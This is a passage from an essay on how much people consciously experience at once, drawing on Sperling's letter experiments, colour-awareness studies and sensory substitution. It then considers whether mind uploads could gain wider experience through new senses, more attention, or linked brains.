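Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the measurements but interprets them more narrowly. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. The rest is handled by her spinal cord, her sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism, and the measurements don't count it. Jiang therefore takes ten bits per second to be the rate of high-level choices, the slowest and most compressed part of a much busier system. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their behaviour.

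Zheng and Meister think our inner lives feel far richer than they are. A person could do or think any one of about a thousand things (2^10) in the next second, and she feels as though she could do them all at once.

Yet behaviour is a poor guide to experience. Someone who watches clouds for an hour makes almost no choices but is still fully conscious. Zheng and Meister say that throughput would be hard to define for dancing or dreaming. Their figure of ten bits per second measures how fast people use information, and people may well experience a great deal that they never use.

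*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) directly estimates the content of experience at 200,000 bits or more per moment, by adding up the smallest differences people can detect in each sense. This may be too high, because people detect such small differences when they attend to one thing, and they may not experience at once everything they could tell apart.

### Twelve letters in a twentieth of a second

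George Sperling's experiments of 1960 started the modern dispute about how much people experience at once. He showed volunteers a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They could name only four or five, although they often insisted that they had seen more. Sperling then asked for a single row. He played a high, middle or low tone to say which one, and he played it just *after* the letters had vanished. People now named about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose. They couldn't have known which row to remember, so about the same share of every row must still have been available when the tone sounded:

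letters available = share of the chosen row reported × letters shown = 0.76 × 12 ≈ 9

When the tone came a second late, the advantage was gone.

Ned Block argues that Sperling's volunteers experienced all or nearly all of the letters as particular shapes, but could report only about four because of limits on attention and working memory, the store that holds information for immediate use. He concludes that experience "overflows" what people can report. He also relies on a 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues. They showed people eight rectangles, removed them, and then showed them again, sometimes with one turned. People could normally keep track of about four. If a cue pointed to one rectangle's position while the screen was blank, they did as well as if they had kept track of six or seven.

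Block's opponents reply that the brain might have stored the extra letters unconsciously until the tone drew attention to them, so before the tone a volunteer might have experienced four letters and a vague impression of others. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues put rotated and mirror-reversed letters in the rows that volunteers weren't asked about. The volunteers often failed to notice and still believed they had seen only ordinary letters. At least part of the feeling of having seen every letter therefore comes from expectation.

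Dennett, Cohen and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, think people see more than the few objects that attention can hold, but far less than they suppose. People perceive the rest as a summary made up of what psychologists call ensemble statistics, such as the average size, colour or direction of a group. Someone walking past a tree sees a mass of green leaves moving left, without seeing the shape of each leaf. Dennett and colleagues argue that these summaries and a few attended objects account for the whole experience.

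This view would be closer to Block's if summaries needed no attention. In 2014 Zohar Bronfman and colleagues asked people to remember the letters in one row and judge how varied the colours were in the other rows. The colour judgement didn't harm their memory for letters, so the researchers concluded that people experience colours they aren't attending to. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence against the idea that such colour judgements need no attention, and *Ensemble perception requires attention* argues that summaries of every kind need some. But *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception* found that people searching for an odd item in a group picked up more about the group than their explicit reports suggested, though they may have done so unconsciously.

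### The colour nobody missed

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested the question in virtual reality. They showed each of 160 people five 20-second filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street dance, and let them look around freely. In one scene, after seven seconds of full colour, the headset began to drain the colour from everything outside a circle that followed the person's gaze. The colour faded over five seconds, and the surroundings stayed black and white for the last eight. The size of the circle differed between four groups of 40 people.

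| Radius of the coloured circle | People who failed to notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° covers less than a twentieth of the visual field. Nearly a third of the people who saw colour only inside that circle noticed nothing wrong.

People missed the grey surroundings even though their eyes could detect them. When the researchers showed them afterwards what had happened, every one of them could see the grey and was astonished to have missed it. Attention made a large difference. Another 20 people who watched deliberately for the loss of colour could detect it half the time when the coloured circle reached out to about 37.5°. Memory may help too. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, links awareness of colour at the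 edge of vision to what people remember of the scene.

The people who noticed nothing might have experienced colour that wasn't there, filled in from expectation. They might have experienced nothing definite at the edges, or they might have experienced grey and failed to register it, which is easy to do when a change takes five seconds. Only the last possibility fits easily with Block's view. But if people can experience a grey world while believing it to be colourful, their beliefs about their own experience are unreliable, and Block's reading of Sperling depends on such beliefs.

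There are also reasons to distrust the tests. Rosenholtz (2020) argues in *Demystifying visual awareness* that peripheral vision keeps a lot of useful information but loses the kind that many laboratory tasks require. Other tasks may require decisions that are too complicated. *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* includes suggestions that researchers could learn more from how people naturally describe a scene, or from what skilled artists draw. Cohen himself told Medical Xpress (2016) that it is very hard to measure consciousness objectively without confusing what people experience with what they can report.

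The experiments show that people overestimate how much detail they experience. But they can't rule out that people experience more than they can report, because every method so far relies on some kind of report.

### What sharper virtual senses would add

An ordinary simulated eye would lose most of the added detail in a sharper virtual forest, but engineers could bypass the eye and send the detail straight to the model of the visual cortex. Even then, the upload's attention and working memory would still select a few objects and summarise the rest.

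Whether this would widen the upload's experience depends on which interpretation of Sperling's letter experiment is right. If experience is sparse and summarised, the extra detail adds almost nothing until the upload's attention also expands. If Block is right, the upload might experience more with finer images in its cortex model, even though it could report no more than before. Engineers could then never tell from its reports whether they had widened its experience.

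Cohen and colleagues' result also suggests that a virtual world could save computation by showing colour and fine detail only where its inhabitants are looking, and that most of them would never notice. Some headsets already do this with detail.

Running an upload faster doesn't let it experience more in each second of its own time. A 100,000-word novel takes about ten and a half hours to hear at 160 words a minute, a pace that suits most listeners. At k = 1,000, an upload would finish it in 37.5 wall-clock seconds, but would still experience ten and a half hours of listening. If an upload typed at k = 100, an outside observer would measure 1,000 bits per second, the kind of rate Zheng and Meister expect from machines that drive cars. By its own clock, the upload would still be typing at ten bits per second. To let it experience more at once, engineers would have to change what its brain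 model does in each emulated second.

### New senses for an old brain

Adding a sense is the change best supported by evidence from humans. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points that pressed on the backs of blind volunteers. With practice the volunteers could recognise objects and faces from the pattern on their skin. Once they controlled the camera, they began to perceive the objects as in front of them. Later devices turn pictures into sound, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness. Some people blind from birth have learned to read large letters this way.

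These devices replace a missing sense. In 2005, Saskia Nagel and colleagues tried to create a new one with a belt whose northernmost vibrator always buzzed. After six weeks, two of the four people who wore it said their sense of space had changed and that they could feel where places lay relative to one another. The other two noticed much less. Four people are too few to show how often this happens, but an adult brain can apparently turn an unfamiliar signal into something more like perception than like reading a compass.

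More receptors don't guarantee more experience, though. Some women carry genes that should give them a fourth type of cone, but when Gabriele Jordan and colleagues (2010) tested 24 of them, only one could reliably make the extra colour distinctions. But Katherine Mancuso and colleagues (2009) gave the gene for the missing pigment to adult squirrel monkeys born red-green colour-blind, and within months the monkeys could tell the colours apart.

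Uploads could have some new experiences without any change to the brain. Every natural light that excites the eye's medium-wavelength cones also excites at least one of the other types. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a laser to stimulate almost nothing but medium-wavelength cones, and their five volunteers described a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. A programmer could do the same in a simulated eye by editing the numbers that represent cone activity.

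The new blue-green gave volunteers more variety but not more experience at once, because they saw it instead of another colour in the same place. The belt has a similar but less obvious limit, since someone who attends to north has less attention for everything else. None of these experiments measured whether people experienced more in total. If experience is as sparse as Dennett and colleagues think, a new sense would mostly compete with the old ones for the little that people can experience at once.

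New senses seem to pose little threat to the person who gets them. Nagel's volunteers kept their memories, tastes and relationships.

### Holding more in mind

Widening attention and working memory would go further, but attempts to do this in humans have mostly failed. Starting in 1978, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student, known as S.F., to remember digits read aloud. After about 230 hours of practice, he had gone from repeating about seven digits to repeating 79. But when they switched to letters, he managed only about six. He had learned to group digits into familiar units, many of them running times, and his working memory had not grown.

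Long-term storage probably does not limit how much people learn. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who took in ten bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The brain's synapses could hold at most around 50 terabytes. With that capacity, an upload could learn at ten bits per second for more than a million emulated years before running out of room. However, Zheng and Meister call the 50 terabytes a vast overestimate, and nobody knows how efficiently a brain uses its synapses.

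The tighter limit is that people think about one thing at a time. When two tasks arrive together, the second has to wait. A guest at a party can follow any conversation in the room, but only one at a time, and even chess grandmasters work through possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that having 1,000 thoughts in parallel, at ten bits per second each, would shrink the gap between sensing and acting from a factor of 100 million to 100,000. But he also called our inability to think in parallel a deep mystery. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that neural engineering might never get around the limit.

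Engineers can edit an emulation far more freely than a living brain, so Zador may be too pessimistic about uploads. But they would still need to know what to edit, and Zheng and Meister offer one clue from evolution. The earliest nervous systems probably steered animals towards food, and since an animal can move in only one direction at a time, it needed to make only one decision at a time. If human thought grew out of those systems, that limit may be built into the whole brain, in which case adding a few million simulated neurons in one area wouldn't remove it.

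The best human example of parallel attention comes from patients whose doctors treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that these patients could search a display about twice as fast when the items were spread across both halves of their view, as if each half of the brain were running its own search. People with intact brains weren't any faster with the items spread out. But after the surgery, the patients often couldn't compare what they saw on the left with what they saw on the right. Researchers still argue about whether such patients have one stream of consciousness or two.

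An upload with a thousand separate streams of attention would face the same tradeoff on a larger scale. If the streams share nothing, the upload has become something like a thousand people with a common past, and running a thousand copies would have been simpler. For one person to experience all thousand streams together, some part of the mind has to combine them, and a human brain may be unable to expand its capacity to do that.

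A person might survive this sort of change if it came slowly. A child's working memory grows over the years, and nobody thinks the child becomes someone else. That is harder to say of an upload that goes to sleep able to hold four things in mind and wakes able to hold four thousand. Its habits of worrying, joking and choosing all formed when it could attend to only a few things at once, and most of them might make no sense to the mind that wakes.

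### Linking two minds

Engineers could also try to widen experience by joining one mind to another. Existing links between human brains carry very little information. In 2019 a group at the University of Washington connected three people at a time in a game like Tetris. Two players watched the screen, and the third had to decide whether to rotate a block without being able to see where it would land. Electrodes picked up each watcher's yes or no, and a magnetic pulse passed it on to the third player as a flash of light or no flash. Each message carried one bit, and the groups chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

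Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head, have a much thicker connection. A bridge of tissue links their thalamuses, the regions deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. Their family and doctors report that one twin can tell what the other is looking at and taste what the other eats. Most of the evidence consists of such reports and informal tests. If the reports are accurate, a person can experience things through someone else's senses and remain herself, since the twins have distinct personalities and quarrel with each other.

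Sharing thoughts and skills would be harder than sharing a view. Jiang points out that copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would work only if it fitted the second pianist's hands, muscle control and past experience. Emulations of different people would have the same difficulty, because each brain stores what it knows in its own way. Two copies of one person could understand each other much more easily, at least until their lives diverged, but they would have the least to share.

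Under integrated information theory, only the most integrated set of parts in any overlapping group is conscious. If engineers kept strengthening the connection between two brains, the pair would eventually become more integrated than either brain alone, and a single mind would replace the two. Someone who linked their brain to another to experience more might therefore not be the one who has the wider experience.

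### Whether wider experience is better

A mind can have more experience without having wider experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and there would be no objection to it on that score, which Bostrom finds implausible. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. If identical brains shared one experience, nobody could then cause any pain, since the same pain would already exist elsewhere.

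Bostrom then asks when the second experience begins. Someone could take a computer that runs an upload on copper wires and slide a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half carries the same signals as before. Bostrom thinks the second experience arises at this step, when the halves become able to work independently, and not later, when somebody pulls them apart. If the insulation covers only some of the parts, it may duplicate only part of the experience. If it lets signals across at random, there can even be a fractional number of experiences, between one and two.

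Engineers often run important programs on two sets of hardware in case one fails. If both sets ran an upload independently and in step, then by Bostrom's account there would be twice as much of its pleasure and pain, but the upload would notice no difference. The upload would notice if its mind were widened, but it is less obvious that widening it would make anything better.

If welfare rises faster than the size of a mind, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest it might, minds that experience more at once would be very valuable. Blindness gives us a reason to doubt this. If a pleasure counted for more when it belonged to a broader experience, a blind woman's enjoyment of a concert would count for less than her sighted neighbour's, even if both enjoyed it equally. Hardly anyone believes this, or thinks that she is less conscious or that her interests should carry less weight when a doctor decides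 whom to treat first.

A defender of wide minds can reply that blindness may not narrow experience very much. The sighted neighbour, absorbed in the music, probably experiences little of what is in front of her. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found in 1996 that blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read braille. Perhaps a blind person's attention is as full as anybody else's, but filled with different things. If so, the example shows that the number of senses doesn't matter, but leaves open whether attention wide enough for several concerts would.

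Hedonists would want to know whether simultaneous pleasures add up. Suppose music, food and conversation are each worth +1 an hour. A mind with room for all three might get +3 an hour from a dinner party, while a mind in which they compete might get little more than +1. Human pleasures seem to compete. In 2013 Reine van der Wal and Lotte van Dillen found that people remembering a long number rated food and drink as less intense than people remembering a short one did. If widening attention removed that competition, hedonists would have a reason to want wider attention.

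Even then, wide minds would have more welfare without having a higher moral status. Moral status concerns how much a given amount of enjoyment counts, which is separate from how much a being can enjoy. Philosophers haven't settled whether the two can vary independently in subtler ways. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

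Pains compete for attention too, and people often use distraction to relieve them. Since around 2000, Hunter Hoffman and colleagues have let burn patients play in a snowy virtual world while nurses clean their wounds. Patients usually report less pain than without the headset, and the researchers think this is because the game takes up attention the pain would otherwise get. An upload with a thousand streams of attention could use one for the game and would still have plenty left to feel the pain.
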